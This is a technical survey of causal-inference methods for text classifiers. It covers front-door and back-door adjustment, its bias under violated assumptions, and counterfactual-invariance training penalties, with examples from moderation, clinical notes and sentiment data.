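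A linear example shows how large a direct effect can be before front-door adjustment becomes less accurate than no adjustment. All variables have variance 1. The effect of treatment on mediator is 0.6, the effect of mediator on outcome is 0.5, and an unmeasured confounder adds 0.2 to the association between treatment and outcome. The treatment also has a direct effect e that bypasses the mediator, so the true effect is 0.30 + e. Front-door adjustment returns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 whatever e is, so it is off by the size of e. The unadjusted estimate is 0.50 + e, which is always 0.20 too high. Front-door adjustment is therefore more accurate only when e is between −0.20 and 0.20.

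| Direct effect e | True effect | Front-door estimate | Error | Unadjusted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Front-door adjustment is closer to the truth only if e is between −0.2 and 0.2. In general, the direct effect has to be smaller in size than the confounding the method removes.

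A developer cannot measure confounding and the direct effect separately, but can estimate their sum, which is the coefficient on the treatment in the second regression. This coefficient is 0.2 + e, so it is 0.3 when e = 0.1 and 0.5 when e = 0.3. If confounding and the direct effect have the same sign, front-door adjustment helps when confounding makes up more than half of the coefficient. The developer can only determine whether it does by using knowledge from outside the data.

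*Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models* (Thoemmes and Kim, 2023) uses data on 935 Korean students to estimate how much confidence in mathematics raises later test scores, with hours of study as the mediator. On a standardised scale, the unadjusted estimate was 0.297 and the front-door estimate was 0.075. The difference of 0.222 may reflect a supportive home, which could raise both confidence and scores. But confidence may also raise scores by reducing anxiety during the test, a route that bypasses study hours. If such routes account for more than half of the difference (0.111), the unadjusted estimate is closer to the true effect.

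A separate second mediator, if omitted, is also a path around the first. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), in an earlier version of *The Paper of How*, simulated 100,000 cases in which two separate mediators each carried an effect of 0.25. The front-door estimate was 0.498 with both mediators, close to the true total of 0.5. With only one it was 0.246, further from the truth than the unadjusted estimate of 0.703. Omitting a mediator did no harm when the two formed a chain, because each then carried the whole effect. A developer who treats a model's written reasoning as the mediator between its prompt and its action must likewise assume that the prompt affects the action only through that text.

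Measurement error in the mediator opens a similar gap, because part of the effect no longer passes through what the developer has measured. From Thoemmes and Kim's formulas, if the measured mediator has correlation λ with the real one, and the other variables contain no error, the front-door estimate is

ab × λ²(1 − a²) / (1 − λ²a²)

In the example without a direct effect, a λ of 0.8 reduces the front-door estimate from 0.30 to 0.16. A λ of 0.6 reduces it to 0.08, which is slightly further from the truth than the unadjusted estimate of 0.50. Errors in the mediator don't affect the unadjusted estimate, because it doesn't use the mediator. This difference matters if the mediator is itself the output of a classifier.

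### Confounding of the mediator

Thoemmes and Kim derived the bias for violations of every condition, alone and together. Let p be what an unmeasured common cause adds to the correlation between treatment and outcome, as the 0.2 did above. Let q be the same quantity for treatment and mediator, and r for mediator and outcome. The two biases are

unadjusted: p + qb
front-door: qb + (a + q)(r − pq) / (1 − (a + q)²) − e

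The following table applies these formulas to one violation at a time, with a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and p = 0.2.

| Violation | Front-door bias | Size of violation | Front-door bias | Unadjusted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −e | e = 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Common cause of treatment and mediator | qb − (a + q)pq / (1 − (a + q)²) | q = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Common cause of mediator and outcome | ar / (1 − a²) | r = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

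The product pq is collider bias, because the second regression controls for the treatment, which is an effect of both hidden causes. So the confounding p, which front-door adjustment is supposed to remove, still biases the estimate whenever q is not zero.

Because pq enters with a minus sign, it can offset the other bias from q. In the example, the front-door bias is 0.02 at q = 0.1 and 0.01 at q = 0.2, but −0.13 at q = 0.3. A stronger violation can therefore cause less bias than a weaker one. Separate violations can also cancel. When e, q and r are all 0.1, the total bias is 0.06. If e is −0.1 instead, the errors add up to 0.26, slightly more than the unadjusted bias of 0.25.

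The denominator amplifies any remaining confounding, as adjusting for an instrument does, most strongly when the treatment nearly determines the mediator. With r = 0.05 and no other violation, the front-door bias is 0.05 if a is 0.6 and 0.49 if a is 0.95. A good mediator therefore needs plenty of variation that comes from neither the treatment nor anything else that affects the outcome.

A single hidden variable will often affect the treatment, mediator and outcome, as distress would if the ranking software also responded to other signs of it. Bellemare and Bloem simulated this with a true effect of 0.25. They raised the confounder's direct coefficient on the mediator, Γ, from 0 to 2 and found that front-door adjustment was better than no adjustment until Γ reached about 1. At that point, the direct coefficient is four times the confounder's average effect on the mediator through the treatment,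 which is 0.25 in their equations. Those equations imply biases of 0.21 with front-door adjustment and 0.30 without it at Γ = 0.5, and 0.64 with it and 0.60 without it at Γ = 2. In this set-up, front-door adjustment reduces bias somewhat when the violation is weak and adds little bias when it is strong, although both estimates are then useless.

Thoemmes and Kim also compared the bias of front-door adjustment with the bias of no adjustment across a grid of positive and negative coefficients. When every violation was possible, front-door adjustment did at least as well in only 27% of combinations. Without a direct effect, the figure rose to 67%. Also ruling out a common cause of treatment and mediator raised it to 70%, while ruling out a common cause of mediator and outcome instead raised it to 90%. They conclude that the absence of a direct effect is the most critical assumption for front-door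 adjustment.

The risk in practice is probably lower than 27%. In the grid, the direct effect is a number between −0.9 and 0.9, with an average size of 0.5. Confounding is the product of two such numbers, with an average size of 0.25. Before Thoemmes and Kim discarded impossible combinations, the direct effect was therefore twice as strong as the confounding on average. A developer whose mediator carries most of the effect faces a lower risk.

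### Which adjustment is more precise

Suppose now that the developer has measured both the confounder and the mediator, and that the graph is right. Both adjustments are then unbiased, but their sampling errors differ. In a linear model with n cases, the approximate variances are

back-door: Var(y | x, u) / (n × Var(x | u))
front-door: [b²(1 − a²) + a² × Var(y | x, m) / (1 − a²)] / n

where u is the confounder and Var(y | x, u) is the variance in y that x and u leave unexplained. The two terms of the front-door variance come from the two regressions. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 cases, with a true effect of 0.30 and confounding of 0.2 in every row.

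| Confounder → treatment | Treatment → mediator | Back-door standard error | Front-door standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

Back-door adjustment is imprecise when the confounder nearly determines the treatment, because few cases then share a confounder value but differ in treatment. Front-door adjustment has the same problem when the treatment nearly determines the mediator.

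A developer can also combine the two methods by estimating a as before and estimating b by regressing the outcome on the mediator and the confounder. In the first row, this reduces the standard error to 0.017. However, the combined estimate relies on the assumptions of both methods, so it is wrong if there is a bypass or a second, unmeasured confounder.

In the first row, with 1,000 cases, a bypass of 0.1 already produces an error more than four times the front-door standard error. Developers of safety systems often have far more cases, so they should rarely base the choice on precision.

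### Job training and early voting

Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, compared front-door estimates with a randomised experiment from the National JTPA Study, which evaluated a US job training programme. The study also has data on a separate group of eligible people who had not signed up. The treatment was signing up, the mediator was turning up for the training, and the outcome was earnings over 18 months.

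Nobody could attend without signing up, which simplifies the formula for the effect on those who signed up:

effect = share who attended × (mean earnings of attenders − mean earnings of no-shows)

The front-door estimate uses no data on people who never signed up. Among adult men, 42.7% of those who signed up did not attend. The estimate was $1,375, which implies that attendees earned about $2,400 more than no-shows.

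Glynn and Kashin expected this estimate to be too high, because men who turn up are probably more diligent and would earn more anyway. Diligence would then be a common cause of the mediator (turning up) and the outcome (earnings). To correct for this, they subtracted the earnings gap that existed between the same two groups before the programme, which lowered the estimate to $1,345. The uncorrected estimate was also within the experiment's 95% confidence interval, though somewhat above its central estimate.

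For married men, front-door adjustment came closer to the experimental result than standard adjustment, which used the people who had not signed up as controls, with each of twelve sets of background variables. The standard estimates were too low without data on earlier earnings and too high with it, while the front-door estimates barely changed.

Fosse (2016), in *Front-Door Adjustment*, lecture slides on Glynn and Kashin's work, gives simplified formulas that help to explain the result. If diligence is a yes-or-no trait, then

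back-door bias = effect of diligence × (diligent share of sign-ups − diligent share of non-sign-ups)
front-door bias = effect of diligence × (diligent share of sign-ups − diligent share of no-shows) − direct effect of signing up

Suppose diligence is worth $4,000, and 60% of those who sign up are diligent, compared with 50% of no-shows and 30% of people who never sign up. If signing up has no direct effect, the front-door bias is $400 and the back-door bias is $1,200. Front-door adjustment has the smaller bias even though its conditions are violated, because no-shows are more like attenders than people who never sign up are.

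The same paper includes a case where the method failed. Glynn and Kashin estimated how much Florida's early voting programme raised turnout in 2008 among people who had voted early in 2006, using early voting in 2008 as the mediator. Turnout among people who voted early in 2008 was 100% by definition, while the comparison group included everyone who stayed at home. The plain front-door estimates were implausibly large. Glynn and Kashin then subtracted the corresponding estimates for people who had voted by absentee ballot in 2006, whose turnout the programme should hardly have changed, and found small positive effects.

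The job training result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme. Heckman and Smith report in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* that the experiment covered only 16 of more than 600 training centres. The Florida result shows how badly front-door adjustment can go wrong when the mediator measures almost the same thing as the outcome.

### Shared rides and tips

Bellemare and colleagues looked for a setting in which all three conditions hold. They used 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019 to estimate whether agreeing to share a ride makes passengers less likely to tip. Frugal passengers accept sharing for the lower fare and also tip less, and no variable in the data measures frugality. The mediator is whether a passenger who agreed to share actually shared the ride. The company's software determines this from the demand for similar trips, and about 30%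 of those who agreed rode alone.

Both estimates controlled for the fare and for the combination of route and two-hour time slot. In the regression without the mediator, agreeing to share appeared to lower the chance of a tip by 6.3 percentage points. In the front-door regressions, agreeing raised the chance of actually sharing by 67.7 points, and actually sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points, which multiply to a reduction of 0.8 points. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent effect comes from the kind of passenger who agrees to share. The front-door estimate applies only to passengers who agreed, since nobody can share without agreeing to.

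There is no experiment to check this result against. The treatment's coefficient in the second regression was −5.5 points, which the method attributes entirely to frugality. If more than half of that were a direct effect of agreeing to share, the unadjusted estimate would be closer to the truth than the front-door one. Agreeing could affect tips through the fare, without going through the mediator, because passengers who agreed paid $9.69 on average while the others paid $13.39, and people tend to tip in proportion to the fare. Bellemare and colleagues control for the fare because they argue that it influences the choice rather than results from it. Without that control, the front-door estimate grows to 1.4 points and the unadjusted one to 8.1, so the broad conclusion still holds.

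Bellemare and Bloem earlier tried the method on data from randomised experiments, including one in Mali that gave some rice farmers free fertiliser. Half of these farmers got the recommended amount and the rest got half as much, and the amount served as the mediator. The experimental estimate of the effect on fertiliser use was 64 percentage points, and the front-door estimate was 60. The close match is weak evidence for the method, because random assignment had already removed the confounding and they had left the treatment out of the second regression. When they included it, the estimate fell to 1 point. The regression then compared full with half amounts among the treated farmers, nearly all of whom presumably used some fertiliser.

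### Do the conditions ever hold?

Many economists have avoided front-door adjustment because they doubt that its conditions hold in practice. Bellemare and colleagues cite Guido Imbens as an example. The doubt applies even to Pearl's standard illustration, in which smoking causes lung cancer through tar in the lungs. Smoking might also cause cancer by routes other than tar, which would break the first condition. A hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer, which would break the third.

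Bellemare and colleagues reply that credible cases exist, especially where people choose the treatment but software or chance determines the mediator. They suggest studies in which users choose to open an app and an algorithm then decides which feature or promotion they see. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, reply instead that front-door adjustment can be useful even when its conditions fail, provided its bias is smaller than that of back-door adjustment. Considering the two biases together can also sometimes narrow the range in which the effect must lie.

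The second reply is stronger, and the job training data support it. But a developer who relies on it must argue that any bypass or hidden common cause is small compared with the confounding, rather than that there is none, and the developer can't measure the bypass, the common cause or the confounding from the data.

A site that runs its own ranking software can more easily meet the second and third conditions, because it can log and adjust for everything the software uses to rank a message, or add some random variation to the ranking. Neither step helps with the first condition, because readers respond to a message's wording as well as its position on the page. Front-door adjustment is therefore better suited to studying how ranking spreads harm than to measuring how much the words themselves contribute, which is what a text classifier's developer usually wants to know.

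## Adjusting a text classifier for a known confounder

A developer can build a classifier that uses back-door adjustment if the training data include the confounder, such as the forum each message came from. The confounder doesn't have to be known for new messages. The adjusted classifier loses less accuracy than an unadjusted one when the link between confounder and label changes, but it is usually slightly less accurate when the link stays the same.

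### From the formula to a classifier

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, introduced the method. For the forum example it has three steps:

1. Represent each training message by its words plus two extra features, one per forum. The feature for the message's own forum has the value v, and the other has the value 0.
2. Train a logistic regression on all these features to predict harm.
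3. Score a new message once as if it came from forum A and once as if it came from forum B. Then average the two scores, weighting each forum by its share of the training messages.

Let s be the sum of the weights of the message's words, and let a and b be what each forum adds to the log-odds of harm. The prediction is

P(harmful) = P(A) × σ(s + a) + P(B) × σ(s + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

This always rises with s, so the averaging in step 3 never changes which of two messages gets the higher score. It only affects the level of the scores, and therefore how many messages exceed a threshold. Step 2 protects against misleading slang, because the forum features change the weights the words receive.

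Bayes' rule shows why this helps. For a message with words x from forum z, the log-odds of harm are

log [P(x | harmful, z) / P(x | harmless, z)] + log [P(harmful | z) / P(harmless | z)]

Suppose the share of harmful messages in forum B falls, but its members still phrase harmful and harmless messages as before. Then only the second term changes. An adjusted classifier accounts for that term in its forum features, so its word weights remain valid. An ordinary classifier includes the term in the weights of each forum's typical words, so those weights become outdated.

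### The scaling constant

Training normally includes a penalty on the squares of the weights, which makes the forum features compete with forum-specific words. To add c to the log-odds, a forum feature with the value v needs a weight of only c/v, so a larger v makes the feature cheaper to use. Suppose that k slang words occur in every message from forum B and in none from forum A. The penalty is smallest when the words account for a share of

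k / (k + 2v²)

of the difference between the forums. A single such word keeps a third of the difference if v = 1 and 0.5% if v = 10. If there are 200 such words, they keep 99% and 50%. The right v therefore depends on how thoroughly the text gives away the confounder.

In an experiment on Twitter users, Landeiro and Culotta found that accuracy under a large shift was flat for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 percentage points and levelled off from about v = 10. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, also give a way to choose v. They resample the training data into many pairs of training and validation sets in which the confounder's link to the label differs, and pick the v that maximises

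mean F1 − (standard deviation of F1) / λ

F1 is a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. On the Twitter data, setting λ = 1 gives v = 10. A developer who cares more about average performance would raise λ and get v = 5, while one who expects a shift would lower λ and might choose v = 50.

### Experiments with a changing link

The Twitter task was to predict from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta drew training and test sets from 6,000 users, varying the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90% while keeping the overall numbers of men, women, New Yorkers and Angelenos fixed. When the link between gender and city reversed from training to test, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60%, while the adjusted classifier with v = 10 reached 81%. When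 the link did not change, adjusting lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The weights of words such as "bestie" and "makeup" moved close to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" fell only slightly.

A simpler method is to discard training examples until the confounder and label are unrelated. This worked about as well on the Twitter data under strong shifts, but it did about ten points worse than the other methods at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with the horror genre as the confounder. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the data meant discarding most of it.

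Tests that resample existing data favour the adjustment, because resampling leaves the wording within each combination of label and confounder unchanged, as the method requires. Two tests used naturally occurring shifts. In the first, the classifier inferred Canadian politicians' party from their speeches, and the confounder was whether that party governed. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. With five training examples from the later parliament, discarding data was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. Once there were 58, adjustment was more accurate than discarding data.

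In the second test, Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers on tweets by members of the US Congress from late 2013 and used them to predict the party of other members until August 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. Its correlation with party drifted by up to 0.4, and over that range the F1 of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64. The adjusted classifier's F1 was about the same without drift and about 0.08 higher at the largest drift.

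### A badly measured confounder

Training data often omit the confounder. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta use a second classifier to guess each user's gender. If 20% of the guesses are wrong, at the same rate for men and women and for every label, the measured correlation between gender and label shrinks to 60% of its true size. The gender features then look less informative than they are, and the text classifier keeps more weight on the misleading words.

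The proposed correction uses the error rate of the second classifier, which guesses the confounder, to estimate the confounder's true correlation with the label. It then changes individual guesses until their correlation with the label matches that estimate. With a gender classifier whose F1 was 0.784, the correction raised the location classifier's F1 by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts, almost to the level reached with the true genders. When the gender classifier's F1 was below about 0.65, the corrected guesses gave worse results than the uncorrected ones.

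Moderation systems face this problem with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a finding that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Dialect is an obvious variable to adjust for, but a site would usually have to guess it from the same text it is judging. Those guesses may be wrong more often for offensive tweets than for others, and the correction does not account for this.

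Adjusting for dialect would not correct biased labels, even if dialect were recorded perfectly. Suppose annotators call the same joke offensive 20% of the time in one dialect and 40% in another, and the difference is due entirely to prejudice. If the dialects are equally common, the adjusted prediction is 30% for both. The classifier then treats the dialects equally, but the annotators' error affects its predictions for both.

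### Clinical notes and hate speech from two sources

Ding and colleagues applied the method to their 4,405 clinical notes. A pain clinic's notes document drug abuse about twice as often as an intensive care unit's. They attribute this difference mainly to how each site's notes were selected, so it could easily change in another sample. They trained on 2,000 notes, with drug abuse documented in 50% of the clinic's notes and 20% of the intensive care unit's. The intensive care unit's rate was therefore 0.4 times the clinic's in training, and they varied this ratio from 0 to 10 in test sets of 500 notes.

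The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every positive note ranks above every negative one. With features that record only which words occur, the area ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 without adjustment and from 0.90 to 0.94 with it. When positive notes became more common in the intensive care unit, adjustment raised the area by 0.02 to 0.04. At the largest shift, it raised the area by 0.04 to 0.06 when the features came from Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. But when the clinic's rate of positive notes exceeded the intensive care unit's by more than it had in training, the unadjusted classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02, because the clinic's typical wording had become an even better predictor. The measure depends only on how the notes rank, so the averaging step did not affect these results.

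*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with embeddings from Llama 2, a much larger language model, and added a moderation task. The moderation data combined 41,144 posts that annotators had written and altered to challenge classifiers, 46.1% of them hateful, with 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum, 12.2% of them hateful. Positive examples made up 48% of the clinical notes and 44% of the hate-speech data in these tests. The table shows how much the area under the curve changed for each unit of the logarithm of the test ratio, where zero means the shift had no effect.

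| Text features | Clinical notes, unadjusted | Clinical notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

On hate speech, adjustment removed 95% of the sensitivity with word features but only about half with the largest model, possibly because the researchers used v = 10 throughout, even though that model's embeddings have 8,192 dimensions that can encode the source. They leave open which value of v suits each model.

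A classifier can have a figure near zero and still be poor, since random guessing would also be unaffected by the shift. With word features, adjustment lowered performance overall, especially on hate speech. The embeddings produced better rankings, even though they were more sensitive to the shift.

### How likely a shift must be

If adjusting improves performance by g when the link changes and reduces it by c when the link does not, adjusting helps on average when the probability of a change exceeds c / (c + g). For the Twitter data, the loss is 2 points and the gain is about 20, so the threshold is 9%. For the clinical notes with Sentence-BERT, c is the loss from a shift in the other direction, and the threshold is between 14% and 33%.

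These thresholds assume large shifts, and adjusting helps less when the shift is small. The loss from adjusting when there is no shift also varies by task. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted which Twitter users smoke, again with gender as the confounder, adjusting lowered F1 by about 5 points if the link between gender and smoking stayed the same, even with the true genders. If adjusting raised F1 by 5 points under a shift, that shift would have to be at least as likely as no shift for the expected gain to offset the expected loss.

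### Recent work on moderation

Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies back-door adjustment to toxicity, moderation or safety classifiers. The closest is *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the clinical-notes studies. The software includes 19 training methods, and the paper's main comparison covers all of them except back-door adjustment.

One of their tests used the same two sources of hate speech. Hateful posts were four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. Accuracy on the combination of source and label that each classifier handled worst was 51% with ordinary training and 61% when the researchers discarded data to balance the sources. Most of the methods that did not simply resample the data try to make the model ignore the source, and none of them exceeded 58%.

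Tan and colleagues still suggest back-door adjustment for classifiers whose accuracy drops sharply in simulated shifts. Discarding data also becomes impractical when a confounder has many rare values, such as hundreds of small forums. But a developer with enough messages for every combination of forum and label should probably try balancing the combinations first, because balancing needs no scaling constant and has worked better on recent moderation data.

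*Forgive or forget* (2026) instead uses front-door adjustment, and applies it to a search engine rather than a classifier. To keep toxic content out of audio search results, its method rewrites each query in six toxic styles and averages the resulting rankings.

### When the variable is not a confounder

All of these classifiers assume that the variable affects both the text and the label. Landeiro and Culotta found a case where it barely affected the text. When they predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive, adjusting for whether the business sold food improved F1 by up to 20% under strong shifts, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender lowered F1 slightly below that of ordinary logistic regression. Men and women wrote such similar reviews that a classifier trained to tell them apart reached an F1 of only 0.64. There was little confounding to remove, and the extra features mainly led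 the model to overfit.

The loss can be much larger if the variable helps predict harm. Suppose a joke about suicide hurts someone 60% of the time in a support group and 5% of the time on a film forum. If half the messages come from each, the adjusted score is 32.5% in both, which is far too low for the support group and far too high for the film forum. A developer who knows where a new message was posted, and expects the difference between the forums to last, should use that forum's score instead of the average.

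Context can reverse a feature's effect. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) simulates a platform that decides which comments need a response first. Neutral comments get higher priority in ordinary community threads, while toxic ones do in moderation-sensitive threads. A logistic regression that gives each word a single weight cannot represent this reversal. A more flexible model could, but if the two effects were equally strong and the two kinds of thread equally common, averaging over both kinds would cancel the effect of toxicity.

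Adjusting for a consequence of harm also weakens the classifier. Suppose that 80% of messages with a certain slur are harmful, compared with 20% of the others, and that both kinds are equally common. Readers report 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. A developer who mistakes reports for a confounder and adjusts for them gets these scores:

| | Harmful, if reported | Harmful, if not reported | Adjusted score | True share |
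|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the slur | 97% | 31% | 64% | 80% |
| Without the slur | 69% | 3% | 36% | 20% |

A site that blocks messages with scores above 70% would now let the slur through. More reliable reports make the problem worse, because if a report indicated harm perfectly, the words would add nothing to the prediction and both scores would be 50%. A large scaling constant also makes it worse by reducing the weight of the words that reveal harm.

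## Training a classifier to ignore features assumed to be spurious

Instead of leaving a spurious feature in the text and correcting for its cause, as back-door adjustment does, a developer can train the classifier so that its output does not depend on the feature. The right way to do this depends on the causal graph, and a training penalty suited to a different graph can make the classifier more sensitive to the feature than it would be with no penalty. Even with the right graph, ignoring spurious features is worthwhile only if their link to the label is likely to change a lot.

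### What counterfactual invariance requires

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test: change a part of a text that should not matter, and see whether the prediction changes. A sentiment classifier, for example, should rate praise for Mexican food and the same praise for Indian food alike. Let X be the text, Z the attribute that should not matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

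f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with probability zero. Developers can require the same of a reward model, for instance with respect to an answer's length.

If Z is a writer's use of slang, X(z′) is the message the same writer would have posted without it. Nobody observes both versions, so a developer cannot use ordinary data to check whether a classifier gives them the same output. Veitch and colleagues therefore use the causal graph to derive a statistical independence that every invariant classifier must satisfy and that a developer can test on ordinary data.

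### Which independence each graph implies

The label may be an effect of the text or a cause of it. Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so a classifier that predicts helpfulness from the text predicts an effect from its cause. A film review's star rating expresses an opinion the reviewer held before writing, so in that case the label causes the text.

In both cases the attribute and the label may correlate for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. They may share a confounder, such as the type of product. Book reviews may be more upbeat than clothing reviews, and book buyers may be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. The correlation may also come from selection. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will correlate with high ratings in that data set.

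An invariant classifier can use only W, the part of the text that Z does not affect. Y is the label, U is an unmeasured confounder, and S is inclusion in the data. The independence follows from d-separation.

| Direction | Why Z and Y correlate | Path between W and Z | What an invariant classifier satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding | W ← Y ← U → Z | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
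| Label causes text | Selection | W ← Y → S ← Z | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Text causes label | Confounding | W → Y ← U → Z | f(X) independent of Z |
| Text causes label | Selection | W → Y → S ← Z | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

When the text causes the label and there is confounding, the label is a collider, so it blocks the path unless it is held fixed. With selection, training only on the included cases holds the collider S fixed, which opens the path, and holding the label fixed closes it again. The last row also requires that W and Z together contain everything the text reveals about the label. Otherwise Z may also affect the label through the text, and holding the label fixed would open that path.

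In moderation data, the text causes the label when annotators judge existing posts, but the label causes the text when a developer asks people to write hateful posts. The hate-speech data in the previous section combined posts of both kinds, so neither causal graph fits all of it.

### From independence to penalty

Veitch and colleagues turn each independence into a penalty. For an attribute with two values, the penalties are

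marginal penalty = D(f(X) when Z = 0, f(X) when Z = 1)

conditional penalty = the same distance among cases with Y = 0, plus the same distance among cases with Y = 1

Here D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus λ times the penalty. In fairness research, the two independences are called demographic parity and equalized odds, so the graph also determines which of these criteria follows from counterfactual invariance.

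The two penalties generally conflict, as two invented data sets show. In the first, the label is whether the writer meant to hurt someone, and this intent causes the text. The writer meant to hurt someone in 80% of messages with slang and 20% of messages without it. A classifier that ignores slang flags 90% of the messages meant to hurt and 10% of the others. In the second data set, the label is whether the message did hurt a reader. Half of all messages contain a threat, whether or not they contain slang, and slang occurs only in a forum with vulnerable readers. A message has a 10% chance of hurting a reader, plus 40 percentage points if it contains a threat and another 40 if its readers are vulnerable. A classifier that ignores slang flags exactly the messages with threats.

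| Share flagged by a classifier that ignores slang | Label causes text | Text causes label, with confounding |
|---|---|---|
| All messages with slang | 74% | 50% |
| All messages without slang | 26% | 50% |
| Harmful messages with slang | 90% | 64% |
| Harmful messages without slang | 90% | 83% |

Both classifiers are perfectly invariant, yet each would incur one of the penalties. To reduce the marginal penalty on the first data set, a classifier must narrow the gap between 74% and 26%. It can do so by using less of the text's information about intent, or by flagging messages without slang more readily, which would make its output depend on slang.

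### Matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. They first altered the words "the" and "a" in some reviews so that the alteration correlated with the review's score. Reviewers write the text to explain the score, so the conditional penalty matches the graph. When they switched the alteration in each review, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% with the marginal penalty at its best setting. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but it made accuracy very low.

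They then used the reviews' real sentiment as the attribute and tested the classifiers by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The text causes the label when the task is to predict helpfulness votes, and the label causes the text when the task is to predict whether the product has the tag "Clothing". The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to them.

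The matching penalty also gave the best results under distribution shift. In training, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of reviews. When they agreed in 80% of test reviews, the helpfulness classifier without a penalty did worse than chance. The penalised classifiers lost some accuracy on data like the training data because they no longer used the correlation between sentiment and label.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a data set in which the label causes the text, because annotators wrote sentences to contradict, follow from or be neutral towards a given sentence. The annotators often used words like "not" for contradictions, so a classifier can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, while the marginal penalty did not improve it.

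These results support the claim that the penalty must match the graph, but Veitch and colleagues knew the graph unusually well. In the review experiments, they created the correlation themselves by altering words, selecting reviews or setting the threshold for "helpful".

The theory's guarantee is also limited because it only compares invariant classifiers with each other. If only the confounding or selection changes, and the shares of the labels stay the same, the best invariant classifier for the training data is also the best invariant classifier for the new data. (When the text causes the label and there is confounding, the text and the confounder must also contribute to the label additively.) A classifier that is not invariant may still do better on both datasets. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful, but a classifier that is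 invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail. Similarly, if anger leads people to make threats, a moderation classifier that is invariant to anger must ignore those threats.

### Independence does not guarantee invariance

A classifier can satisfy the right independence condition and still depend on the attribute. Suppose half of all messages are about football, regardless of their slang or harmfulness, and a classifier flags football messages that contain slang and other messages that don't. It flags 50% of messages with slang and 50% of those without, among harmful and harmless messages alike, so both penalties are zero. But removing the slang from a message would always reverse the classifier's prediction.

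*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that this problem is general, because no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change. The share of flagged messages does limit it. It follows from the paper's example with two binary variables that if a classifier flags 10% of messages with or without slang, changing the slang could reverse between 0% and 20% of predictions, because the classifier may flag entirely different messages in the two cases. If it flags 50%, the range is 0% to 100%.

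The football classifier is useless for detecting harm, so the prediction loss would steer training away from it. This may be why the matched penalties worked in the experiments even though the theory does not guarantee that they will. Still, a penalty of zero is weak evidence of invariance, so a developer should also test the classifier on edited messages.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the only invariant classifier gives every input the same output. Dialect may come close to this case, since it can influence vocabulary, spelling and grammar throughout a message, and a useful classifier could then be only approximately invariant.

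### Comparing environments instead of naming the feature

The penalties above require a label for the spurious attribute. Invariant risk minimization needs only training data from several environments, such as forums. Its usual form minimises

Σe [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ(f) is the average loss in environment e and w multiplies all of the classifier's scores. The slope is zero if no environment would benefit from making every score slightly more or less extreme. If slang is a strong sign of harm in one forum and a weak one in another, scores that rely on it will be too cautious in one and too confident in the other, so the penalty rises.

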